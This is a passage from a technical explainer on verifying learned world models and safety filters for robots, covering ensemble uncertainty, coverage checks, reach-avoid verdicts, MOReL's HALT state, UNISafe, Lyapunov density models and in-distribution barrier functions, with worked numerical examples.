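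The ensemble scores tracked the model's error better than they tracked distance from the data. If we pick one transition at random from the tenth with the largest errors and another from the rest, the ensemble's standard deviation is higher for the first about 90% of the time. The same comparison for the tenth farthest from the data gives 79%. Some predictions far from the data were accurate, and the error along a trajectory came in spikes instead of growing steadily with distance. So a score can be good at detecting errors but mediocre at detecting distance from the data, or the reverse.

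Rare, large errors were also hard to isolate. For the worst 1% of errors, the best score had an average precision of only 0.27, so about a quarter of the transitions it flagged were among the worst 1%, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of these errors.

In Singh's tests on the four-legged robot, disagreement within the released RWM-U ensemble ranked errors well but greatly underestimated their size. Its rank correlation with the error over 100 steps was 0.90. But even at one step, the average error was 8.3 times the ensemble's standard deviation, and at 100 steps only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation. For a calibrated Gaussian, these figures would be about 0.8 times and 68%.

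This is partly because the five members share 89% of their parameters and receive the same averaged prediction as input at each step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the fraction of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%. Multiplying the standard deviation by a separate factor for each horizon brought that fraction close to 68%, but only 84% of the errors at 100 steps were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian. The largest errors were still too frequent, and ε has to bound them. These results come from one robot with one gait, and the released files do not show which recordings the ensemble was trained on.

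*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing errors outside the data as typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty. The measured rankings largely support that, and the contact experiments suggest that disagreement can also respond to a jump. When Parmar and colleagues trained 100 small networks to predict a bouncing mass, stiffer contact raised the variance between networks by 309%, though it raised their squared error by 413%. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that, for predictions from camera images, the link between uncertainty and error can break down over time, because imagined states drift towards familiar ones while the error grows.

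A penalty or an alarm can work if the score ranks state-action pairs well by model error, but a verifier needs a known bound on the error for every pair whose score is under the threshold. No correlation below 1 between score and error guarantees such a bound.

### Is coverage at least a necessary check?

A defender of coverage tests can reply that they were meant to check a necessary condition, not to prove accuracy, and that they remove predictions nobody could justify.

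The robot tests included accurate predictions far from the data, so a prediction can be accurate without coverage. Whether coverage is needed to justify a prediction depends on what the engineer already knows. An engineer who knows almost nothing about the machine has no reason to trust the model away from the recordings, as in the earlier example of two machines with identical data. But if physics guarantees that the running example has the form ax + bu, two exact recordings that aren't multiples of each other determine the dynamics everywhere, and requiring coverage would rule out safe trajectories for no benefit.

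The check's usefulness also depends on which trajectory it examines. In four of the examples above, every pair on the model's trajectory is covered, so a check made in advance finds nothing wrong. A monitor that follows the true system does raise an alarm before each failure:

| Cause | Start | Model's error at the first step | True system leaves the data | True system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
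| Latch between recordings | 0.495 | 0.225 | step 3 | step 4 |
| Unlogged payload | 0.6 | 0.1 | step 3 | step 5 |
| Worn actuator | 0.7 | 0.1 | step 4 | step 6 |
| Constant error of 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 | step 6 | step 9 |

The alarm often comes too late. Suppose it triggers the emergency brake from earlier, which pushes with a force of 0.6, and suppose the payload and the wear weaken the brake as they weaken other actions. Then only the system with the constant error of 0.02 recovers. A monitor that compared each prediction with the measured outcome could raise the alarm after one step, if its sensors were accurate enough. Braking then would also save the machine with the worn actuator, but not the one with the latch or the one with the payload.

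## How is leaving the data counted as a failure in a reach-avoid problem?

The proofs so far only have to show that a system avoids failure, but most systems must also reach a goal. In a *reach-avoid* problem, the system must reach a target set within the horizon without entering a failure set F on the way. In the running example, the target is the set of states with |x| at most 0.1, and F is still the set of states with |x| at least 1.5.

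Coverage enters the problem through a larger failure set. For a fixed controller π, the verifier replaces F with

F⁺ = F ∪ { x : (x, π(x)) ∉ D },

so a state counts as a failure if it is dangerous or if the controller's action there is uncovered. The controller in the running example never pushes harder than 0.4, so this moves the edge of failure from 1.5 to 1. Written out in full, the claim is

for every start x₀ there is a t ≤ T such that x_t is in the target, x_s ∉ F for all s ≤ t, and (x_s, u_s) ∈ D for all s < t.

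The data need not cover the state-action pair at arrival, because the claim ends before the machine carries out that action. An ordinary reach-avoid tool that takes F⁺ as its failure set checks this last pair too, so it is slightly stricter than necessary. The error bound ε must still hold on D, and the verifier must widen its sets by ε at each step.

### When the controller is still to be chosen

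If nobody has fixed the controller, a state can have both covered and uncovered actions, so the verifier has to judge pairs instead of states. It needs three functions: ℓ(x), which is negative exactly in F; r(x), which is negative exactly outside the target; and d(x, u), which is negative exactly outside D. For a detector with score s and threshold τ, d is τ − s. The verifier then computes

V₀(x) = min{ ℓ(x), r(x) },

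V_{k+1}(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max[ r(x), max over u of min{ d(x, u), V_k(g(x, u)) } ] }.

The outer minimum makes the value negative at dangerous states. The expression in square brackets is non-negative if the system has already reached the target or if some covered action leads to a state from which it can reach the target within k more steps. So V_k(x) is at least zero exactly when some sequence of at most k actions takes the model from x to the target without failing or leaving the data. To allow for model error, the verifier replaces V_k(g(x, u)) with the lowest value of V_k within ε of g(x, u).

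In the running example, actions of up to 0.4 can bring the state to the target in one step if |x| ≤ 0.33, in two if |x| ≤ 0.49, and in five if |x| ≤ 0.71. Allowing more steps moves this limit towards 0.8 but never past it, because beyond 0.8 the state grows even under the largest action the data covers.

Now suppose the machine can push with a force of up to 0.6, like the emergency brake described earlier. A push of 0.6 takes the true state from 0.95 to 0.825, and further pushes bring it to the target. But the recordings contain no push above 0.4, so d is negative for all of these actions and V_k(0.95) is negative for every k. The negative value means only that no covered route leads from 0.95 to the target, even though the machine can get there.

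### Why a departure needs its own verdict

A verifier that reports only "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish a crash inside the data from a departure from the data. It should return one of three verdicts for each start: proved, refuted inside the data, or undecided because of a departure. Whichever event comes first decides the verdict. If the model's trajectory leaves D at step 1 and crashes at step 4, the start is undecided, because the crash relies on predictions there is no reason to trust.

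The running example, with its usual controller and a horizon of ten steps, produces all three verdicts:

| Size of the start, \|x₀\| | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.784 | Arrives at the target, with every pair covered | Proved |
| From 0.785 to 0.805 | Stays in the data but does not arrive in time | Refuted |
| From 0.806 to 1 | Leaves the data before arriving | Undecided |

If the starts are spread evenly over [−1, 1], about 2% are refuted and 19% are undecided. Someone who saw only "pass" and "fail" would conclude the controller fails from more than a fifth of its starts.

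The undecided starts could succeed or fail. From 0.95, three machines that would produce the same recordings have different outcomes. The true system fails at step 4. The machine that saturates at |x| = 1 stays at 1.1 forever, so it neither crashes nor reaches the target. A third machine, with a spring beyond |x| = 1 that throws the state back to 0.5, would reach the target three steps after the spring acted.

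A verifier can get the three verdicts by solving the problem twice. The strict run counts leaving the data as a failure, and any start that passes it is proved. The lenient run counts leaving the data as a success, and any start that fails it is refuted. All other starts are undecided. Passing the lenient run proves little, as the earlier false proofs showed, because that run merely assumes trajectories stay in the data.

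A refutation means that the real machine will fail from this start, provided the error bound holds. Suppose the controller had the wrong sign and pushed outwards with 0.4 at x = 0.9. The next state would be 1.75, and since the pair (0.9, 0.4) is in D, the real machine would crash. Collecting more data wouldn't help, so the engineer would have to change the controller, the starting set or the time limit.

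An engineer can use a departure to find where the data run out. The trajectory is reliable up to its first uncovered pair, so the real machine will reach that pair, to within the accumulated error. The engineer can record more data near the pair if it is safe to do so, look for a physical law that covers it, or choose a controller that keeps the machine away from it. In the running example, recordings out to |x| = 1.31 would change the verdict on 0.95 to a refutation, or to a proof for the machine with the spring.

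When ε is above zero, a refutation has to hold for every state that the error allows. With ε = 0.05 and the wrongly wired controller, a start at 0.9 leads to a state between 1.7 and 1.8, and every state in that range is a failure. A start at 0.75 leads to a state between 1.475 and 1.575, which may or may not be a failure. Imprecision leaves this start undecided, so a tighter error bound might settle it. Slack in the reachable sets can also leave a start undecided, and finer computation might then settle it.

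### The HALT state in MOReL

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, build the strict treatment of departures into the model itself. They work on offline reinforcement learning, where a program uses a fixed set of recordings to find a controller that collects as much reward as possible. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's distribution of next states is guaranteed to lie within a total variation distance α of the true one. It labels every other pair "unknown". They point out that the model may well be accurate at an unknown pair, because the label reflects only what someone can guarantee. (The definition suits noisy systems. For a deterministic machine, any error at all in the predicted state gives a distance of 1.)

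Whenever a controller uses an unknown pair, the modified model moves to an extra state called HALT. HALT is *absorbing*, meaning the system can never leave it, and it gives a large negative reward at every step. Training then steers the controller away from unknown pairs without any change to the training algorithm.

This makes the modified model pessimistic. Let R be the largest possible size of a reward and γ the discount factor, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. If HALT gives −R per step and the starting distribution is known, a controller's total reward in the modified model exceeds its true total by at most

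2γRα / (1 − γ)².

The modified model can underestimate the true total by this amount plus

2R / (1 − γ) × E[γᴴ],

where H is the step at which the controller would first use an unknown pair on the real system, and E is the average over runs. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, totals lie between −100 and 100. If the first unknown pair comes at step 10, the second formula gives 181, so the model's total may say almost nothing about the true one. If it comes at step 500, the formula gives 1.3. The first formula gives 19.8 even for α = 0.001, so the guarantee needs a very accurate model.

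HALT is never better than the worst known outcome, so the trained controller may choose a small but certain harm over an unfamiliar action that is probably harmless. But HALT is only a penalty, and enough reward can outweigh it. Discounting also reduces the penalty for leaving the data later, whereas in a reach-avoid problem, leaving at step 500 invalidates the proof just as leaving at step 5 does.

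The size of the penalty also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it zero reward, which discourages leaving the data only if the remaining rewards would have been positive. If every step had a negative reward, a policy could avoid further negative rewards by leaving the data.

In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues replace the guaranteed detector with an ensemble of four models and call a state-action pair unknown if the largest disagreement between the models exceeds a tuned threshold. This detector has no such guarantee, but on simulated walking robots the modified model's total rewards never rose far above the true ones during training. Without HALT, controllers often got worse after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which suggests that they were exploiting the model's errors.

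*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this hard division with MOPO, a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward. In tests by Kidambi and colleagues on a standard set of twelve tasks, MOReL averaged 64 points and MOPO 37, though MOPO did better on all four tasks with a simulated cheetah. These scores measure reward, so they don't show which method prevents more accidents.

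### Safety filters that work from camera images

If a robot has to avoid spilling a bag of sweets, the failure is hard to describe in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe outputs the margin ℓ(z), which is negative in the failure set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure set with an image while the robot is running.

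The next step is to find the set of latent states from which the robot will fail whatever it does. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes this set, traditionally on a grid. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have used grid methods in practice only on systems with up to six state coordinates, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. One of the latent states that Nakamura and colleagues use has 544 coordinates, so they approximate the set with reinforcement learning.

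They solve the *safety Bellman equation*,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin on the trajectory when the robot acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that the robot can't avoid failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so many good moments can compensate for one crash, but a minimum never forgets the crash. The equation has no target, so it covers only the "avoid" half of the problem. A separate *task policy* tries to reach the goal.

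Training uses a discounted version,

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

because repeated updates then converge to a single answer. The discount also limits how far ahead the filter can recognize danger. Suppose the margin is 1 now and will drop to −1 for good in k steps, whatever the robot does. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γᵏ, which is negative only if γᵏ is above one half. With γ = 0.85, the filter recognizes such a failure up to 4 steps ahead, and with γ = 0.9999 up to 6,931 steps ahead. For their robot arm, Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

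At run time, the filter predicts the result of the task policy's action. If the value of the predicted state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep the value as high as possible takes over. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution would give an assurance "only with respect to the data" used to train the world model and the classifier.

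### How UNISafe adds departures

In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region absent from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions gets no training signal to prevent the car from entering.

UNISafe, whose calibration was described earlier, treats unreliable predictions as failures. The disagreement within its ensemble gives an uncertainty u for each transition. This uncertainty belongs to a pair, whereas the margin in the safety Bellman equation belongs to a state. UNISafe solves this by adding u to the state that the transition leads to. The state becomes (z, u), and the margin becomes

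min{ ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The second term is negative exactly when the uncertainty is above the threshold τ. In an exact, undiscounted solution, κ would make no difference to which states count as unsafe, since it never changes a sign. In a learned solution, it affects how strongly the fallback policy avoids uncertainty compared with known hazards.

The minimum combines known failures with departures from the data, so a negative value doesn't show which of them the robot faces. This was a problem in a test where a car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square area. Leaving the square was safe, but the model was highly uncertain outside it, so the filter would have penalized cars for leaving safely. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to remove the penalty outside the square. An engineer with a real robot would need some other way to know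 that the region outside the data was harmless.

UNISafe can also respond to model uncertainty at run time. If the task policy's action looks unsafe, the filter checks the uncertainty of the fallback action. The robot carries out the fallback if this uncertainty is below τ, but if it is above τ, the robot halts and a person should intervene. In a demonstration, the robot kept working when a wooden block had an unfamiliar colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting is reasonable for an arm at a table, but not for a drone in flight.

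### Why the filter has to check pairs

World models tend to predict familiar-looking states even for unfamiliar inputs, so checking only the predicted state can miss that a trajectory has left the training data. In the earlier example, the network trained on recordings from a single controller predicted an ordinary state for a pair outside its data, but that pair actually led to failure.

In the simulated-car test described earlier, the filter recognized only 56% of unsafe states when a density estimator scored latent states alone. Seo and colleagues found that scoring latent states together with actions raised this to 87%, while the share of safe states the filter accepted fell only from 99% to 98%. When the fallback policy drove the car from safe starts, 64% of runs stayed safe with the state score, 77% with the state-action score and 97% with UNISafe's ensemble, which also scores state-action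 pairs.

Berger and colleagues found that long predictions drift towards familiar states, which can hide a growing error even when pairs are scored. The minimum in the safety Bellman equation gives some protection, because a single transition above the threshold keeps the value negative however familiar the later states look. But if the ensemble fails to flag a transition that leaves the data, the later ones may not reveal the mistake.

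*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a filter to decide when to take over. The filter can predict the next latent state and evaluate that, or it can evaluate the current state and proposed action directly. The paper concludes that prediction is likely to work better if the vision network is well suited to a world model, and direct evaluation if it is not. Both scores measure danger, not coverage by the training data, but direct evaluation has the advantage of not depending on a predicted state.

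Neither approach can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, and the filter then has to treat them alike.

### Block plucking and Jenga

In the main simulated test of UNISafe, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs that included both successes and failures. Seo and colleagues then tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

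| What the filter counts as failure | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Known failures and departures | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

Counting departures from the data as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with counting only known failures, and the robot completed slightly more of its tasks. But the filter replaced about five times as many actions, and more runs ended without success or failure. A version that did not subtract random noise from its uncertainty had an 18% failure rate, but 28% of its runs timed out.

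The filter also needs examples of failure. When it learned only from successful runs, and so had to treat every failure as a departure from the training data, the failure rate was 0.28. That version had half as many training runs, which may explain part of the difference.

With a task policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs, adding the filter that accounted only for recorded failures raised the failure rate from 0.44 to 0.51. An overconfident fallback policy can evidently be worse than the policy it replaces. UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 0.15, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%.

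Seo and colleagues also tested whether penalizing uncertainty during training could replace a filter. A task policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks had different sizes, weights and friction. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. They used one fixed penalty strength, so a larger penalty might have reduced failures, though probably with more timeouts.

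Counting departures matters most when the data contain few failures. For the car with the obstacle in the middle, the training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that avoided danger and a varying number of random runs. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

| Random runs in the data | Known failures only | Known failures and departures |
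|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without random runs, the filter that relied on known failures did no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, the data covered the dangerous region well enough that counting departures from the data as failures made no difference.

In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, removing a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data were 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random motion without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the filter for known failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. They had given the older filter a stricter margin to make the comparison fair. The test shows that UNISafe can interrupt dangerous actions, but replaying failed runs doesn't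 show how often it would interfere with good ones. The tower's arrangement also varied only slightly.

Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe "does not formally guarantee zero failure rates". Their calibration guarantee covers only the detector, not errors in the world model on familiar inputs, in the failure classifier or in the learned value function. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

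### Measuring the error while the robot runs

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a change that coverage can't detect. They trained a world model of a simulated car on an ordinary floor, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The positions and steering commands were all covered by the training data, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low across the state space, and the car hit an obstacle.

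Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. It sets a radius from the prediction errors so far and evaluates an action by the lowest value of V within that radius of the predicted next state. The reach-avoid equations make the same allowance for ε, but the filter keeps estimating ε during the run. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered the car away in time.

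The method can react only after the robot has met the error, so it can't replace a check made in advance. Its guarantee limits only the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius, while a verifier would need a bound that holds at every step. The limit on that share is the sum of two chosen tolerances and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. With a tolerance of 0.1 for the online updates and an update size of 0.05, that term is still 0.19 after 100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is false if the floor is slippery in the new run but never was during calibration.

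## What keeps a system inside the data for ever?

If the controller isn't fixed yet, picking a covered action at every step is not enough to keep the system inside the data, because a covered state may have no covered action that leads to another covered state. In the running example, D contains every pair with |x| at most 1 and |u| at most 0.4. At 0.7, the action −0.1 is covered and leads to 0.95, which is still inside the data. But from 0.95, even the strongest covered action, −0.4, leads to 1.025, so the system is bound to leave the data.

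A planner that looked one step further would have rejected −0.1, but a system can also leave the data many steps later. Above 0.8, even under the strongest push the data covers, the state's distance from 0.8 grows by half at every step. A trajectory that starts at 0.801 leaves the data at step 14. Those that start closer to 0.8 take longer, so however far ahead the planner looks, some trajectory leaves just after that.

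Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls such states "irrecoverable". Her example is a drone that flies straight at a tree because its next step is clear, and detects the tree too late to turn.

### Invariant sets of pairs

A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system in the set for ever. With actions of at most 0.4, the largest such set in the running example is [−0.8, 0.8].

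Coverage concerns pairs, so Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, extend the definition to them. A set of state-action pairs is *state-action control-invariant* if, after the system carries out any pair in the set, some sequence of further actions keeps every later pair in the set. The largest one inside D consists of the pairs with

|u| ≤ 0.4 and |1.5x + u| ≤ 0.8.

At 0.7, this allows only actions between −0.4 and −0.25. A controller that always picks from this set doesn't need to look ahead, because the set excludes every pair that leads to a dead end.

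The invariant set must lie inside D, which rules out the interval [−1.1, 1.1] from the original false proof.

### Lyapunov density models

A *control Lyapunov function* gives each state a number that some available action will not raise. A system that starts below a given level can therefore stay below it. Kang and her co-authors define a similar function for pairs and tie its levels to the density P of the training data. Let s(x, u) = −log P(x, u), so that a low score means plenty of data. A continuous function W is a *Lyapunov density model* if

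1. for every pair (x, u) there is an action u′ with W(f(x, u), u′) ≤ W(x, u), and
2. W(x, u) ≥ s(x, u) for every pair.

Choose a density c and let τ = −log c. Their main theorem is that the pairs with W ≤ τ form a state-action control-invariant set in which every pair has density at least c. For any pair in the set, the first condition guarantees a next action that doesn't raise W, so the next pair is also in the set, and the argument repeats for ever. The second condition gives s ≤ W ≤ τ, so every pair in the set has density at least c.

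Some functions satisfy both conditions and are useless. If the density never falls below some positive number, W can be a constant equal to the highest score, and the theorem then says only that the density never falls below its minimum. The most useful choice is

W(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of s(x_t, u_t).

W is the worst score along the best possible sequence of later actions. Kang and colleagues prove that if W is continuous, the pairs with W ≤ τ form the largest invariant set that the density cut-off allows. The same W works for every cut-off c, so an engineer can choose c after computing W.

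To compute W, start with W₀ = s and repeat the *backup*

W_{k+1}(x, u) = max{ s(x, u), min over u′ of W_k(f(x, u), u′) }.

Each round extends the lookahead by one step. If even the best continuation scores worse than the pair itself, the pair takes on that worse score.

### The backup on five states

One example has five positions on a line, numbered −2 to 2, and an action is a whole number that the system adds to its position. The data contain only the pairs in the table. At position 2 they contain the ten actions 0 to 9, each with density 1/60.

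Since a high score means a low density, we can work with densities directly. In each round, we give each pair the lower of its own density and the highest value available at the next position.

| Pair | Next position | Density | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At −2, stay | −2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| At −1, go left | −2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| At 0, go left | −1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
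| At 0, go right | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/60 |
| At 1, go right | 2 | 1/6 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| At 2, stay | 2 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| At 2, move right by 1 to 9 | 3 to 11 | 1/60 each | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 1/6, five pairs are covered, but only the first three belong to the invariant set. The first round removes the move from 1 to 2, because position 2 has no action with density 1/6. The second round removes the move from 0 to 1, because the first round removed the only covered move from position 1. A third round changes nothing, so the first three pairs remain.

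Stopping the backup early gives a set that is too large. In the running example, k rounds leave the states with |x| at most 0.8 + 0.2/1.5ᵏ, which is 0.826 after five rounds and 0.803 after ten. None of these sets is invariant, since the states beyond 0.8 all leave eventually. (Kang and her co-authors prove that the rounds converge to the formula for W, but this needs a further condition, such as a finite number of actions. With infinitely many, there could be covered routes of every finite length and none that lasts for ever.)

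### Planning further ahead doesn't help

The five positions are a small version of an example in which planning with a density constraint fails even though the planner knows the dynamics and the density perfectly. Suppose each action earns a reward equal to its own value, so moving right earns 1 and moving left earns −1. The planner looks two steps ahead and requires a density of at least 1/6 for both pairs. From 0, two plans qualify: moving right twice, for a reward of 2, and moving left twice, for a reward of −2. The planner chooses the first and moves to 1. The only covered action there leads to 2, where no action has a density above 1/60. The system could physically turn back at 1, but the data contain no such move.

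A planner that looked three steps ahead would detect the trap, so the general example makes the corridor longer. For a planning horizon of H steps, the data lead H steps to the right with density 1/(2(H + 1)) at each step. At the end of the corridor, they spread over so many actions that the density of each can be made arbitrarily low. The planner always takes the first step to the right. Constraining it with W at a cut-off of 1/(2(H + 1)) leaves only the route to the left, which ends at a position where the planner can stay for ever at that density. Staying in the data therefore lowers the planner's reward from H to −H in this example.

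Planning over a finite horizon could still work if the planner required every plan to end in an invariant set of covered pairs, much as the drone's fallback plans described earlier had to end in a recovery set. In the five-position example, such a planner would go left. But this requires finding the invariant set first, which is what the backup does.

### What happens when W is learned

In practice, Kang and her co-authors estimate the density with a normalizing flow and train a second network to represent W. A third network outputs the next action, so the backup doesn't have to search over all actions. Training uses recorded transitions, so it doesn't need a dynamics model. However, Kang points out that W can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which makes it less effective at keeping the system away from them.

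Their error analysis starts from η, the largest average error made in fitting any one round of the backup, where the average is over the training distribution. An error at one pair then spreads to the pairs that lead to it. To limit this spread, they define the *recoverability* R of a system as the largest factor by which the density can rise along any trajectory that starts at a pair with data. R is 1 if the density can never rise. In the five-position example it is 10, because the system can jump from a pair with density 1/60 to one with density 1/6. With a discount factor γ below 1, they bound the average error in W after many rounds by

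Rη / (1 − γ).

The proof seems to invert the density ratio. It needs to limit how far the density can fall, because an error at a rare pair barely affects the average until the backup passes it to a common pair. Suppose 99% of the data lie at one pair, which leads to a second pair that holds the other 1% and repeats for ever. The density never rises from one pair to the next, so R is 1. An error of 10 at the second pair adds only 0.1 to the average. With γ = 0.5, the next round passes an error of 5 to the first pair. This raises the average error to about 5, but the paper's full bound for two rounds is less than 0.8.

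The discount also weakens the guarantee over time, even if training is perfect. It changes the formula for W to

min over u₁, u₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ s(x_t, u_t),

so a bad score far in the future hardly counts. If W ≤ τ, the score at step t can be as high as τ/γᵗ. For a cut-off density of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed density falls to 0.0014 after 10 steps and to six billionths after 20. Any errors in W grow by the same factor 1/γᵗ.

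Without a discount, the guarantee doesn't weaken over time. In this case, the analysis assumes that every trajectory reaches a region where W and s nearly agree after some fixed number of steps. The experiments used no discount on two tasks and γ = 0.9 on the third.

For continuous states, a bound on the average error of W limits only the volume of the pairs where W is badly wrong, which is not enough for a proof.

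### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and her co-authors tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose depends on insulin doses. The data sets contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions. At each step, a planner sampled between 1,024 and 8,000 actions, discarded those that failed its constraint and used a learned dynamics model to pick the best of the rest. If none passed, a separately trained backup policy chose the action.

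The paper compares W with three alternatives: a cut-off on the density, a cut-off on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. Each constrained planner used its best-performing threshold. The planner constrained by W performed best on all three tasks, and the unconstrained one rarely succeeded. The planners with density and ensemble constraints performed between these two. The paper plots the rewards over five random seeds per task but doesn't state the values.

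Two details of the set-up favoured W. The planners looked only one step ahead, so the density constraint checked only the current pair. For the hopper and the lander, the experimenters also assigned a very low density by hand to recorded states where a run had ended early, such as when the hopper fell. W learned from these labels, whereas the density constraint appears to have used the flow's own output. Labelling failures as low density directly helps a method avoid them, and the experimenters used the failure rate as a stand-in for how often a run left the data.

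### In-distribution barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B is positive or zero on a safe set and negative outside it. From every safe state, some action must keep B from falling too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the set. A controller that always stays within this limit keeps the system in the safe set. The limit can also be used to filter actions, by replacing a proposed action with the nearest one that meets the limit. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the nearest one is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve about a thousand times a second.

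Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train B only on safe recordings. Their loss function has three parts. The first makes B positive at recorded states, the second makes it negative at states labelled as outside the data, and the third penalizes B for falling too fast at the recorded pairs.

To create the outside states, they train a model of which actions the recordings contain in each state. They then sample random actions at recorded states, keep those that this model considers unlikely, and use the learned dynamics model to predict the state each one leads to after one step. The labels therefore depend on the dynamics model's least reliable predictions, those for unfamiliar actions. B also scores states without their actions, so an unfamiliar action can pass if the dynamics model predicts a familiar result.

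They tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images. In the first, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and the training data were 5,000 short, collision-free runs of random motion. In the second, a car had to drive round a square corridor, and the training data were 450 short runs recorded by a person. The unfiltered controllers ignored the obstacles, with one heading straight for its goal and the other driving straight ahead. The table gives the share of time spent in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room) and the total squared change that each filter made to the actions. For each of the two rival filters, it uses the threshold with the fewest collisions.

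| Filter | Collisions, robot | Collisions, car | Change to actions, robot | Change to actions, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% | 0 | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% | 109 | 278 |
| Cut-off on action density | 2.5% | 8.8% | 189 | 751 |
| Cut-off on ensemble variance | 42.9% | 78.6% | 53 | 43 |

The barrier function prevented more collisions than the density filter and changed the actions less, even though the density filter was given the true state instead of images. However, when none of 200 sampled actions passed a comparison filter's test, that filter let the original action through, which made strict thresholds less effective.

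Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee invariance. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points, and B may violate them anywhere in between. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes extending the conditions from a data point to the unsampled region around it as the crux of any data-driven method.

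Tabbara and Sibai (2025) later reported much less favourable results in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*. They trained in-distribution barrier functions for a similar navigation task, using positions instead of images. With a controller that imitated the recordings, the filter cut the share of runs that collided from 21.8% to 3.4%, but it also cut the share that reached the goal from 96.2% to 9.6%. With a controller that steered towards the goal, every run collided. They explain that the recorded runs lay close together, so an unlikely action from one run often led to a state that another run had visited, and training labelled the same states as both inside and outside the data.

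On the image version of the task, where the recorded runs lay further apart, the filter reduced the imitating controller's collisions from 36% to 14%, and 96% of runs still succeeded. Tabbara and Sibai also found the method sensitive to the threshold for unlikely actions, so better tuning might have helped. Their own method penalizes high values of B at states that randomly sampled actions would reach. It had no collisions when given positions and averaged 1.3% when given images, but it has no formal guarantee either.

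### Can a verifier check a learned certificate?

A solver can check a trained W over a whole region, not just at the training points. Suppose π is the network that proposes the next action. The solver must show that, for every pair with W(x, u) ≤ τ,

(x, u) ∈ D, and W(y, π(y)) ≤ τ for every y within ε of g(x, u).

If this holds and ε really bounds the model's error on D, a true system that starts from any of these pairs stays in D for ever. The argument is the same induction as before, with the pairs satisfying W ≤ τ in place of the reachable sets.

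The query covers only one step, yet it proves the property for every horizon instead of ten steps. With the network sizes from the earlier unrolled query and 200 ReLU units for W, it has 900 units instead of 4,800. However, the condition has to hold on the entire invariant set, which may be far larger than the sets reached from a few chosen starts, so the solver may have to split that set into many more pieces.

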